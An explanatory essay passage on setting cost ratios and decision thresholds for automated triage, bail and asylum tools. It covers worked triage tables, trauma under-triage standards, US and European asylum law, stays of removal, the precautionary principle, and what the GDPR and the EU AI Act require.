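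## Choosing the cost ratio and deciding who sets it

Once a designer has described the harms, someone has to decide how much worse one error is than the other. Few people can name a ratio directly, but most can say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. A person who would accept at most twenty has a cost ratio of 20:1, which gives a decision threshold of 1/21, or about 4.8%.

First answers need checking because people tend to overlook costs that nobody has mentioned. When researchers asked members of the public to recommend criminal sentences, those reminded of the costs of punishment recommended less of it, while reminders of its benefits made no difference. A good procedure therefore converts each answer into consequences per 1,000 cases, shows these to the person who gave the answer, and lets them revise it.

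### One round for a triage line

Suppose 1,000 people call a triage line and 100 of them have an emergency, close to the 11% in Yamin and colleagues' main test set. The developer has measured four possible settings.

| Setting | Emergencies caught | False alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Total sent to hospital | Extra false alarms per extra emergency caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 20 | 45 | 125 | – |
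| B | 90% | 12% | 10 | 108 | 198 | 6.3 |
| C | 95% | 20% | 5 | 180 | 275 | 14.4 |
| D | 99% | 40% | 1 | 360 | 459 | 45 |

The last column compares each setting with the one above it, and these comparisons determine which setting suits which cost ratio. Moving from B to C adds 72 false alarms and catches five more emergencies, or 14.4 extra false alarms per extra emergency caught. C is therefore the best setting for anyone whose ratio is between 14.4:1 and 45:1. Dividing C's 180 false alarms by its 5 misses gives 36:1, but this is not its cost ratio, because the totals include false alarms that even the most cautious setting would raise and so don't measure the trade-off people are choosing.

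Suppose five panel members, including patients and hospital staff, first answer 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The person who said 100 learns that this ratio leads to setting D, which sends almost half of all callers to hospital, and lowers their answer to 40. The person who said 50 goes down to 30 for the same reason. The person who said 5 learns that setting A leaves 20 emergencies at home, and goes up to 12. The answers now range from 10 to 40. The panel only has to agree on whether catching five more emergencies is worth 72 more unnecessary visits, not on a single number in that range.

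The consequences have to reflect how common emergencies are among the service's real callers. If only 10 callers in 1,000 had an emergency, moving from setting B to setting C would add about 158 false alarms for each extra emergency caught. The panel's ratios would still be valid, but none would justify using setting C.

Another way to elicit a ratio is the threshold technique, which Hauber and Coulter describe for measuring patients' preferences. A patient chooses between two treatments, and the interviewer then makes the preferred one steadily worse until the patient switches. The US regulator of medical devices used evidence from such a study when it expanded the approved uses of home dialysis. Researchers can also infer thresholds from choices, as in a study that gave 200 clinicians online cases of suspected pneumonia, blood clots and other acute conditions and randomly varied the stated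 probability of disease. The criminologist Wheeler's *Setting the threshold for bail decisions* recommends a graph based on the number of people detained, both for choosing the threshold and for evaluating the tool later.

### The treatment threshold in medicine

In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer considered a doctor who can treat a patient, order a test first, or do neither. If no test is available, their treatment threshold is the decision threshold derived earlier. The cost of a false alarm is the harm of treating a healthy patient, and the cost of a miss is the benefit a sick patient loses by going untreated.

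A test creates two thresholds, as waiting for evidence did in the asylum example. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. If the error rates and relative costs are the same as in that example, and the test does as much harm as the delay did, the thresholds are again 1.7% and 44%.

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues surveyed 41 physicians about patients with pulmonary embolism and acute leukaemia to test whether doctors follow a threshold and which version of the model best explains their choices. One version, based on regret, offers another way to elicit a ratio. A doctor marks on one scale how much they would regret failing to treat a sick patient, and on another how much they would regret treating a healthy one. Dividing the first mark by the second gives the ratio. But a doctor's regret may include fear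 of blame as well as concern for the patient.

### Decision curve analysis

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, used the threshold to judge whether a prediction model is worth using. For *n* patients and a threshold of *t*, they define

**net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)**

The last term, t / (1 − t), is the inverse of the cost ratio, so at 20:1 each false alarm subtracts one twentieth of a caught emergency. Setting C then has a net benefit of 0.095 − 0.180 / 20 = 0.086, which is equivalent to catching 86 emergencies per 1,000 callers with no false alarms. Sending everyone to hospital would have a net benefit of 0.100 − 0.900 / 20 = 0.055.

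| Cost ratio | Best setting | Net benefit of that setting | Net benefit of sending everyone | Net benefit of sending nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:1 | A | 0.071 | −0.080 | 0 |
| 10:1 | B | 0.079 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 20:1 | C | 0.086 | 0.055 | 0 |
| 50:1 | D | 0.092 | 0.082 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these figures over a range of thresholds, but it doesn't show which ratio is right. An analyst can find a sensible range by asking clinicians for the smallest and largest number of false positives they would reasonably accept for each true case. In this example, the triage system does better than both simple policies at every ratio in the table, so the panel could agree to use it before agreeing on a setting. Sending everyone would become the better policy only above 540:1.

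### Trauma triage standards

Trauma care, unusually, has published targets for both errors. *Under-triage* means taking a severely injured patient to a hospital without a trauma centre, or failing to call out the full trauma team. *Over-triage* means using those resources on someone with minor injuries. According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, the American College of Surgeons recommends at most 5% under-triage and the Dutch Health Care Institute at most 10%.

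Papers differ on how much over-triage the American standard allows. The Taipei paper gives up to 35%, *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* gives up to 50%, and *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme*, a Korean study, gives 25–30%. These figures may come from different editions of the standards. The newest edition of the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* came out in October 2026 but takes effect in October 2027. Until then, the 2022 standards, last revised in July 2025, require trauma centres to audit their over-triage and under-triage rates.

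Under-triage and over-triage percentages mean little without their denominators. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team activation criteria in Sweden* reports two very different under-triage rates for the same 50 patients, depending on the denominator. Over-triage rates have the same problem in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026), a study of 281,268 injured patients in Ontario.

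| Errors | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden: 50 severely injured patients who did not get the full team | 93 severely injured patients | 53.8% |
| The same 50 | 1,037 patients who did not get the full team | 4.8% |
| Ontario: 28,494 patients with minor injuries who went straight to a trauma centre | 232,295 patients with minor injuries | 12.3% |
| The same 28,494 | 53,870 patients who went straight to a trauma centre | 52.9% |

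On the second line, the Swedish hospitals appear to meet a 5% limit, although they failed to call the full team for more than half of their severely injured patients. Anyone who uses a published limit as a software setting should first find out which calculation the limit refers to. For this reason, an October 2026 paper, *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center*, warns against comparing its own rate of nearly one in four with the 5% benchmark.

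Trauma systems often fall far short of the targets. In Ontario, 63.5% of severely injured patients first went to a hospital that was not a trauma centre. New guidelines in 2015 cut that rate by about 15% at first, but it then rose by 2.4% a year. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* put under-triage at 24% of severely injured patients in 2023 (30% of women and 22% of men). The Taipei paper states that no inclusive trauma system meets the American or Dutch limit while keeping over-triage acceptable.

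A pair of limits gives no guidance when a hospital cannot meet both, but a cost ratio does. *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* reports that, at one hospital, criteria based on how the injury happened flagged 333 patients, of whom nine were severely injured. That is 36 false alarms for each severe injury. If no other criterion would have caught those nine, keeping these criteria makes sense only for someone who considers missing a severe injury at least 36 times as bad as a false alarm.

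### Who bears each error

People often disagree about the ratio because the two errors harm different people. The patient suffers from a missed emergency, while an insurer or the state may pay for an unnecessary visit. Yamin and colleagues expect an anxious parent at midnight and a public-health payer to want different trade-offs. In criminal justice, a false alarm harms the defendant and a miss harms a victim. Asylum claimants suffer the worst error in their own cases and usually cannot vote for the government that sets the policy.

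Officials also have their own reasons to favour detention. The Penn Gazette describes a parolee who killed four people, and notes that such cases can pressure decision-makers into detaining people who pose no danger. The public hears about the killings, but nobody can identify the prisoners who would have lived peacefully if released. Statistical tools have not necessarily corrected for this. Berk's *Balancing the costs of forecasting errors in parole decisions* (2011) found that parole forecasts had almost always implicitly given equal weight to the two errors, releasing someone dangerous and detaining someone who is not.

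Surveys of the public have produced conflicting results. In one experiment, 575 Americans preferred cost ratios for criminal risk assessments that produce more false alarms than misses, but less extreme ratios than existing tools use. Their choices depended on the seriousness of the offence and on how comfortable they were with numbers. Another survey asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a particular crime or spend a given time in jail. Respondents regarded even short periods in jail as a grave harm, and the researchers concluded that detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime.

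The wording may explain much of the difference. A question about error rates lets people think of false alarms as happening to someone else, whereas the second survey made them imagine both harms happening to themselves. The second approach seems fairer when most respondents don't expect to become defendants, though people who have never been in jail may misjudge what it is like. Clinicians also proposed widely different thresholds for ovarian surgery.

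### Settling the disagreement

One response is to keep a range of ratios. If the triage panel's answers run from 10:1 to 40:1, everyone agrees that callers with a risk above 9.1% should go to hospital and that callers with a risk below 2.4% should not. The panel disagrees only about the callers in between, but the system still needs a rule for them.

Some disagreements arise because one cost ratio has to cover very different harms. In bail decisions, a designer could assign a weight of 1 to needless detention, 1 to a theft after release, and 40 to serious violence after release. If a defendant has a 30% chance of committing theft and a 0.5% chance of committing serious violence, the expected harm of release is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. The expected harm of detention is 0.695, the chance that the person would commit neither crime, so release is better. For a second defendant with a 5% chance of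 each crime, the expected harm is 2.05 for release and 0.90 for detention, so detention is better. Because the first defendant is about three times as likely to reoffend, no single ratio applied to overall risk would lead to releasing the first and detaining the second. Separate ratios are therefore better in principle, but they require reliable risk estimates for serious crimes, which are rare.

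A body that the public can hold to account should choose the cost ratio. Philadelphia's probation department did this for a tool that predicts homicide, choosing a ratio of 10:1 between missed killings and unnecessary close supervision. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees*, the department considered a killing that the tool failed to predict the worse error. If no such body chooses the ratio, the software vendor will set it, or it will be whatever a language model uses by default.

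National bodies and hospitals can also share authority. The American trauma standards list eight criteria for the highest level of response, including a gunshot wound to the chest, and hospitals may add criteria but not drop any. *Interhospital variation in highest-level trauma activation and its association with mortality* (2026) examines 37 American centres because this freedom could lead to uneven care. A similar arrangement could work for software, with a national body setting the lowest acceptable ratio for missed emergencies and each hospital free to choose a higher one after consulting its patients.

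### Should some harms have no price?

Some people object to any ratio. They argue that torture and administrative expense are different kinds of thing, and that it is wrong to suggest that enough of one could balance the other. In their view, a state that calculates how many unwarranted grants of protection equal one return to persecution no longer treats protection as an individual's right.

The usual reply is that every threshold implies a cost ratio, even if nobody states one. An error cap implies one too. If the triage service refuses to choose a ratio but allows at most five misses per 1,000 callers, it will use setting C, the same setting someone with a ratio of 20:1 would choose. Only a state that never removed anyone could avoid the trade-off, and it would in effect be using an infinite ratio.

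This reply is right about thresholds, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, which may be about what a grave harm is weighed against. Someone can accept that a doctor must weigh one patient's possible emergency against the danger that crowding poses to others, and still deny that saving money could justify sending a person to be tortured. A designer can respect that view by counting only harms to people, not administrative savings, as costs of a false alarm. This raises the ratio for asylum, perhaps by a lot, but the ratio is still finite for any system that ever recommends removal.

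### When capacity overrides the ratio

A hospital may not have room to follow the ratio it chooses. Setting C sends 275 of every 1,000 callers to hospital. If the emergency department can take only 200, the service has to use setting B, and ten emergencies stay at home instead of five. If the department can take only 125, twenty stay at home, even if everyone on the panel wanted 100:1. The service should still give the places to the callers at highest risk, but the number of places now determines the threshold.

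The panel's ratio is still useful in arguing for more capacity. Moving from B to C requires 77 more places. At 20:1, catching five more emergencies would avoid 100 units of harm, while the extra false alarms would cause 72. If the hospital publishes both the ratio it wanted and the setting its capacity allows, the public can see that a shortage of beds is causing the additional misses.

In a full department, each false alarm also does more harm because it takes a place from someone else. Suppose that person has a 5% chance of an emergency. At a ratio of 20:1, displacing them adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit of expected harm, which doubles the harm of a false alarm from 1 unit to 2. Sending in a true emergency displaces someone too, so its benefit falls from 20 units to 19. The effective ratio becomes 19:2, or slightly under 10:1. This ratio may also change during the day. *Trauma team activation following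 motor vehicle accidents*, a German study, notes that over-triage is a particular burden outside normal working hours, when fewer staff are available.

Spare capacity is not a reason to flag more people. In *How wide to make the net in actuarial tools*, Wheeler calculates that acting on the 1,000 highest risk scores in his example, rather than on none, is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 32⅓ times as bad as a false alarm, because about 30 of the 1,000 are true cases. That cost ratio may be reasonable if a false alarm wastes a little of an analyst's time, but it is much harder to defend if a false alarm sends someone to prison.

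Hearing slots differ from hospital beds because some claimants can safely wait. If 80 asylum claimants a month are above the threshold for a full hearing and the authority can hear only 50, the other 30 don't have to become misses. The authority can keep the threshold where it is and let them stay until a slot is free. The queue will grow by 30 a month unless the authority adds hearings.

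## Turning legal standards into decision rules

A hospital can choose, within limits, how heavily to weigh one type of error against the other, but an asylum authority or a criminal court usually cannot. Legislatures and judges have already settled much of that weighting, though they rarely state it as a number. Standards of proof set how sure a decision-maker must be, and burdens of proof determine who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Other rules govern what happens while a case is under review, and a few ban an action outright. The designer has to work out which decision rule, if any, each legal rule implies.

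### Standards and burdens of proof

The standard of proof in most civil cases is the easiest to turn into a decision rule. A claimant wins if their account is more likely than not to be true, which sets the threshold at 0.5 and treats a mistake against either side as equally bad. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and judges have generally refused to put a number on that. Blackstone's maxim, if taken to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91, for the probability of guilt.

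But the maxim literally describes a ratio of people, in which ten guilty defendants go free for each innocent one convicted. Suppose two courts each try 1,000 people, know exactly how strong the evidence is, and convict whenever the probability of guilt is above 0.91.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants facing strong evidence | 800, each 99% likely to be guilty | 800, each 95% likely to be guilty |
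| Defendants facing weaker evidence | 200, each 60% likely to be guilty | 200, each 20% likely to be guilty |
| Innocent people convicted | 8 | 40 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 120 | 40 |
| Guilty acquitted per innocent convicted | 15 | 1 |

Both courts treat a wrongful conviction as exactly ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, yet Court A acquits 15 guilty people for every innocent person it convicts, and Court B acquits one. To reach ten to one, Court B would have to acquit about 248 of the 800 people who are 95% likely to be guilty. It would then convict about 28 innocent people instead of 40, but about 276 guilty people would go free. Counting each wrongful acquittal as 1, total harm would rise from 440 to about 552. The ratio of errors depends heavily on which cases prosecutors bring, so a designer told to "respect ten to one" needs to ask whether that refers to how bad each error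 is or how often each occurs.

Purely statistical evidence causes a different problem. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. If the organiser sues a spectator chosen at random, the probability that this person sneaked in is 50.1%, just above the civil threshold. Yet hardly anyone thinks the organiser should win, because none of the evidence is specifically about that person. Legal philosophers call this the proof paradox. Under a rule that only checked whether the probability exceeded 0.5, every spectator would lose if sued, including the 499 who paid. Comparing a model's output with a legal threshold therefore assumes that the law accepts statistical evidence for that kind of decision, which is only sometimes true.

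The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose 15% of claimants from a country face persecution, and a claimant from that country has no documents and gives an interview that neither helps nor harms the claim. A statistical model would leave the risk at 15%, which is high enough to grant protection if wrongly refusing a claim is considered ten times as bad as wrongly granting one. An official who treats anything the claimant has not proved as untrue would refuse the claim, even if they weighed the two errors the same way. In software, the outcome may depend on how a developer codes a blank field.

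### Two thresholds for the same danger

US law has two main forms of protection for people who fear persecution. Asylum is for those with a "well-founded fear" of it. Withholding of removal, the American version of non-refoulement, bars the government from sending someone to a country where their life or freedom would be threatened. In *INS v. Stevic* (1984), the Supreme Court held unanimously that withholding requires a "clear probability" of persecution, meaning that persecution must be more likely than not.

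The "one in ten" figure often cited for asylum comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987). The case concerned a Nicaraguan woman whose brother had been imprisoned and tortured for his political activities. An immigration judge had applied the "more likely than not" standard to both of her claims, and the justices held that asylum requires less. They borrowed an example from the refugee-law scholar Atle Grahl-Madsen, who imagined a country that kills every tenth man or sends him to a labour camp. In his example, anyone who escapes plainly has a well-founded fear. The justices added that a person with only a 10% chance of being shot or tortured can still have such a fear.

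They did not hold that 9% is too low. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the threshold, and the implied cost ratio is 9:1 or higher. Grahl-Madsen's example also relies on purely statistical evidence, so asylum law seems more willing than civil law to accept such evidence.

| | Asylum | Withholding of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10% or lower | 50% |
| Implied cost ratio | 9:1 or higher | 1:1 |
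| Implied harm of unwarranted protection, if a wrongful removal counts as 100 | 11 or less | 100 |
| What the person gets | Broader protection and a route to permanent residence | Protection from removal to one country |
| If the person meets the standard | An official may still refuse | The government must comply |

The two standards contradict each other if their thresholds are meant to reflect the harm done by wrong decisions. Removal to persecution does the same harm whichever form of protection the person applied for, so any difference between the thresholds would have to come from the harm of protecting someone who did not need it. But asylum gives people more than withholding does, so granting it by mistake should be the worse error, and its threshold should be higher. The government similarly argued that a lower standard for the greater benefit would be anomalous. The Court replied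 that meeting the asylum standard (10%) only makes a person eligible for a discretionary grant, whereas withholding is automatic for anyone who meets its standard (50%).

People whose risk falls between the two figures depend on that discretion. Someone with a 30% chance of persecution can be eligible for asylum, but if an official refuses it, or the person missed the one-year deadline for applying, US law may allow their removal to the country they fear. Of 1,000 people removed at that level of risk, 300 would face persecution. A 50% threshold is hard to reconcile with Evans Cameron's reading of non-refoulement, under which states must err on the side of protection. If a designer puts a tool's only warning flag at 50%, where the binding duty starts, officials who could grant asylum would see no warning for anyone between the two figures.

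### "Real risk" and what AI can estimate

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may not remove a person to a country where they would face a "real risk" of torture or inhuman or degrading treatment. In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights refused to let states weigh that risk against the danger the person posed to the public, or demand stronger proof of it from people they considered dangerous. A designer therefore cannot raise the threshold for a suspected terrorist, however much harm might result from letting that person stay. The ban is absolute once the risk is real, but the Court has not defined "real risk" as a percentage, so someone still has to decide how much risk meets the standard.

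In *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Hertz, Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen doubt that AI can help with that judgement. They argue that current models are good at finding non-negligible risks across large datasets, such as financial portfolios, but much worse at judging low-probability outcomes for one individual. They add that developers generally build language models in a way that favours inventing an answer over admitting uncertainty. Asylum also lacks a "ground truth" of correct answers for testing a model, because decisions vary too arbitrarily between officials.

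The lack of ground truth seems the more serious of these problems. Suppose an authority learned what happened to 100 people whom a model had put at 10% risk. If the model were perfectly calibrated, typically 5 to 16 of them would have faced persecution. The number could easily fall in the same range if the true risk were 7% or 14%. Telling these cases apart would take many hundreds of known outcomes, and asylum authorities have hardly any.

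The claim about low probabilities is less convincing. Surgeons already use ADNEX at thresholds around 10%, so a low threshold is manageable when outcomes are available. Human officials have no ground truth either, so nobody can show that they judge small risks better than a model would. The three authors would give AI a supporting role that doesn't require it to estimate the claimant's risk. It could alert officials who have rejected many claims in a row, or set out an explanation for each possible outcome before an official chooses one.

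Stoyanova, in *Artificial Intelligence and Asylum Decision-Making*, responds to the same lack of evidence by treating the harm as mainly procedural, so the questions become whether the claimant could take part, whether the evidence was reliable, and whether the authority explained its decision. This approach has legal support. The refugee-law commentator Johari points to *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had violated the Convention by exposing a man to expulsion without seriously examining his claim, even though it had not expelled him.

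An authority could therefore use a lawful threshold and still breach its duty. According to a legal opinion that Johari describes, the UK Home Office does not tell applicants when it has used AI to summarise their interviews, and does not show them the summary. Applicants cannot correct an omission in a summary they don't know exists, and a lower threshold would not necessarily make up for that.

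### Pausing a removal

Law also treats the two errors differently through its defaults, the rules about what happens while a case is under review. In some countries an appeal suspends removal automatically, while in others the person must ask a court for a *stay*, an order that pauses it. In 1977, the executive committee of the UN refugee agency listed the right to remain while awaiting a decision among its minimum guarantees. The European Court of Human Rights can issue an *interim measure* telling a state not to remove someone until the judges have considered the case. In *Mamatkulov and Askarov v. Turkey* (2005), it held that ignoring such a measure can breach the Convention.

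American courts decide case by case whether to grant a stay. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the government argued that a stay of removal required clear and convincing evidence that the removal was unlawful. The Supreme Court disagreed and applied the traditional four factors: the applicant's chance of winning, irreparable harm to the applicant, harm to others, and the public interest. But it held that removal, though a serious burden, does not by itself count as irreparable harm, because people can continue their appeals from abroad and, as the justices understood it, return if they win.

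The four factors work differently from an expected-harm formula. Suppose a claimant has a 5% chance of winning an appeal, a wrongful removal does 100 units of harm, and a pause does 1. The expected harm is 5 from removal and 1 from waiting, so the formula favours a pause. But under *Nken*, an applicant must show more than a mere possibility of success, however great the harm would be, so a court would probably refuse this stay.

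### Whether removed people come back

The holding on irreparable harm relied partly on the government's claim in its brief that it had a "policy and practice" of helping people return if they won their cases. In a letter to the Court three years later, the Office of the Solicitor General (2012), which represents the US government there, admitted that the claim had suggested a more formal process than existed. The claim rested on emails between agencies. Officials had no established procedure for returns and dealt with them case by case. People had to pay for their own travel, and officials would probably not readmit someone they did not need for further proceedings.

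The freedom-of-information lawsuit that brought out the emails also showed that some people who won their cases had faced significant obstacles to returning. The Office of the Solicitor General still maintained that the Court had been right in principle, because return and restored status would undo the harm of removal alone. Frost's *Academic highlight* reports that the law professor Nancy Morawetz found that the office's briefs regularly include facts about internal government operations that are neither in the case record nor publicly available.

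The government also adopted a written return policy in February 2012, the ICE directive *Facilitating the Return to the United States of Certain Lawfully Removed Aliens*. ICE carries out removals, and Browning (2025) describes in *The Automation of Deportation?* how it also uses risk-scoring tools in detention decisions. The directive defines "facilitating" a return as allowing the person to travel, for instance by issuing a letter that lets them board a flight, which does not have to include paying for the ticket.

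The National Immigrant Justice Center's *Nken v. Holder* reports that the centre and other groups asked the Supreme Court in May 2012 to remove its references to the supposed policy. Courts still use the central holding when they refuse stays. In an order published by FindLaw, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes the holding and rejects a man's claim of irreparable harm because he gave no specific reasons. A claimant who can show a particular danger, such as torture on arrival, has a much stronger case.

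Designers can include the reliability of returns in the calculation. In the earlier asylum example, removing people first and correcting mistakes later had an expected cost of 1.62, compared with 2.26 for waiting, but this assumed that the authority brought back everyone who later tested positive. If it brings back only a share *f* of them, the expected cost becomes 8 − 6.38*f*. Removing first is then better than waiting only if the authority brings back more than 90% of them. At 50%, the expected cost is 4.81, over twice that of waiting. The required share is higher if some people are harmed before they return.

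Kilmar Abrego Garcia's case shows how hard it can be to return someone even when the government admits its mistake. In 2019, an immigration judge granted him withholding of removal to El Salvador. The government sent him there anyway in March 2025, through what it called an administrative error, and the Salvadoran authorities imprisoned him. On 10 April, the US Supreme Court upheld a requirement that the government "facilitate" his release. The Court also told the lower court to clarify what it meant by ordering the government to "effectuate" his return, with due regard for the executive's control of foreign affairs. Government lawyers argued that facilitating meant removing obstacles on the American side. He returned on 6 June, twelve weeks after his removal, to face criminal charges.

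Few removed people have lawyers and publicity on that scale, so his case is weak evidence of how often returns succeed. His removal was a type of error that no cost ratio could have prevented, because a judge had already decided the question of risk in his favour. Software could have helped by blocking any assignment to a removal flight while an order protected the person from being sent to that destination.

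### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a more general approach to serious or irreversible harm, called the *precautionary principle*. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild form, under which states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures against such harm. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

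Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that a strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. In a bail case, a judge cannot be certain that a released defendant will not kill someone, or that a detained one would have been dangerous. If each option needs proof of safety, the judge can neither release nor detain. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people apply it to some risks and overlook the others. Used this way, the principle amounts to an unstated cost ratio.

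Narrower versions avoid this difficulty. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would choose the option with the least bad worst case only when the threats are realistic, their probabilities are unknown, the decision-maker cares little about what the riskier options might gain, and those options have unacceptable possible outcomes. Asylum comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but bail does not, because both release and detention can end in disaster. Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, adds a consistency test that rejects a precaution if the rule recommending it would also forbid it. This would rule out detaining people on slight evidence of danger if slight evidence that detention does harm would be enough to forbid it.

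A developer can build a limited form of precaution into software by using the top of the plausible range for a risk instead of the best estimate. Suppose a claimant's estimated risk is 6%, but the evidence is so poor that anything from 2% to 15% is plausible. If the threshold for protection is 9.1%, using the best estimate leads to removal, while using the top of the range leads to protection. Poor evidence then helps the claimant, in the spirit of the Rio Declaration.

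A drawback of using the top of the range is that the system protects someone whose best risk estimate is 6%, which implies a cost ratio of at least 16:1 instead of the official 10:1. The designer also has to decide which error to guard against when the estimate is uncertain. If a bail tool used the top of the range for reoffending risk, it would recommend detaining people simply because the court knew little about them.

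### What rules on AI require

None of the main laws on AI decision-making sets a ratio for weighing one type of error against another. They mostly regulate who makes the decision and what the developer has to document.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) lists three exceptions: decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A human signature takes a decision outside the prohibition only if the person signing has the authority and competence to change the outcome. Many decision-support tools nevertheless fall outside it. When campaigners challenged a UK tool that sorted visa applicants by risk, the Home Office replied that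 the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them.

Article 22 covers favourable and unfavourable decisions alike, but Palmiotto found that governments automate them differently. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need visas, the software approves an application if its checks find nothing. If they find something, an official decides. Norway does much the same with applications for citizenship and family immigration. The software can therefore wrongly approve an application but cannot refuse one. An official may still give the software's warning too much weight, so human review does not guarantee that refusals are correct.

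Courts have also ruled on how much a score may influence a human decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court held that a German credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if it plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a similar question in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had received six years in prison after a judge cited his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. He argued that he could not check the formula because it was secret, and that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence. The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores, with a written warning about their limitations, but may not treat them as the determinative factor or use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

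It is hard to tell whether a judge has followed that rule. Suppose a judge would choose prison if the chance of reoffending were above 50%, puts a defendant's chance at 40%, and raises that estimate to 55% after seeing the score. The judge can truthfully list several other reasons for the sentence, but would not have chosen prison without the score. Neither the judge nor the defendant can learn from the warning what cost ratio a label such as "high risk" implies.

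The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they help authorities examine asylum claims, including by assessing whether evidence is reliable. It also classifies systems for emergency patient triage and many uses in criminal justice as high-risk. Articles 9 to 15 require developers of such systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and explain how to interpret the output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it.

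Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the developer must state how they measured it. Overall accuracy can hide a high miss rate, so a regulator should ask for the miss rate separately.

Johari criticises an exception in Article 14 that lets states drop the requirement for two people to verify a result in asylum and migration cases. That requirement applies only to remote biometric identification, so it would not cover interview summaries or risk scores even without the exception.

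The Act also bans some uses of AI outright. Since February 2025, it has prohibited using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. No level of accuracy makes such a system lawful, so there is no threshold to set. But the word "solely" leaves room for tools that combine profiling with other evidence.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include asylum. The duties for AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reasons for the postponement are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

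Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, was ready by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has mainly bought itself time.

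Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although the original Act required those meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether moving a decision threshold would count as a significant change. If it might, an authority that found its system was missing too many cases would have a reason to leave the threshold alone.

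The delay does not suspend other law. Johari argues that non-refoulement already requires an accurate record and a real chance to contest it, regardless of when the AI Act's duties begin. This seems right about the obligation, but claimants are left to enforce it through their own cases, often without knowing that the authority used AI.

### Weights, caps and defaults

A designer can encode a legal duty as a weight on one type of error, a cap on how often that error may happen, or a default that applies unless a person decides otherwise. Suppose an authority has 1,000 asylum claimants: 600 with a 2% risk of persecution, 250 with an 8% risk and 150 with a 40% risk.

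| Rule | Protected | Wrongful removals | Unwarranted protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight: cost ratio of 10:1 | 150 | 32 | 90 |
| Cap: at most 12 wrongful removals | 400 | 12 | 320 |
| Default: software may grant protection but never refuse it | 150 at once; the other 850 stay until an official decides | 0 to 32, depending on the officials | 90 or more |

Suppose conditions abroad get worse and the risk for the largest group doubles to 4%. The weighted rule still removes the same 850 people, because 4% and 8% are both below the 9.1% threshold, and wrongful removals rise from 32 to 44. The cap would allow the removal of only 300 of the 600 people in the largest group, so the authority would have to either protect all 600 or treat people with identical risks differently. Under the default, everyone whose case is still open stays in the country, and officials can take the new conditions into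 account.

A weight is the closest match to a standard of proof because it treats people with the same risk alike. However, it does not limit the number of wrongful removals, and it requires a numerical threshold that the law may not specify.

A cap suits a duty that falls on an institution, such as a trauma system's duty to limit under-triage, but it suits an individual right poorly. A cap of 12 could look like permission to return 12 people to persecution, although each of them has the same right as everyone else not to be returned. Checking whether a cap has been met also requires a count of errors, which asylum authorities rarely have.

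Defaults are the easiest of the three to check because an auditor doesn't need to know whether the claimant was really in danger. The auditor can search the records for any removal that went ahead without an official's decision or before an appeal ended. But a default controls only the procedure, so the quality of the final decision depends on the officials. If they approve every refusal that the software seems to favour, a default leads to the same 32 wrongful removals as the weighted rule, but at a later date.

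For asylum, the law most strongly supports combining a low threshold for granting protection, a default that people stay until an official has decided and any appeal is over, and a block on removal while a protective order is in force. Triage has no safe default, since a patient who waits may die, so it depends more on the weight given to each kind of error. In sentencing, a court could let a low risk score support release but never let a high one justify a longer sentence. This would prevent the software from mistakenly lengthening anyone's prison term, but the software could still contribute to the release of someone who goes on to commit a serious crime.

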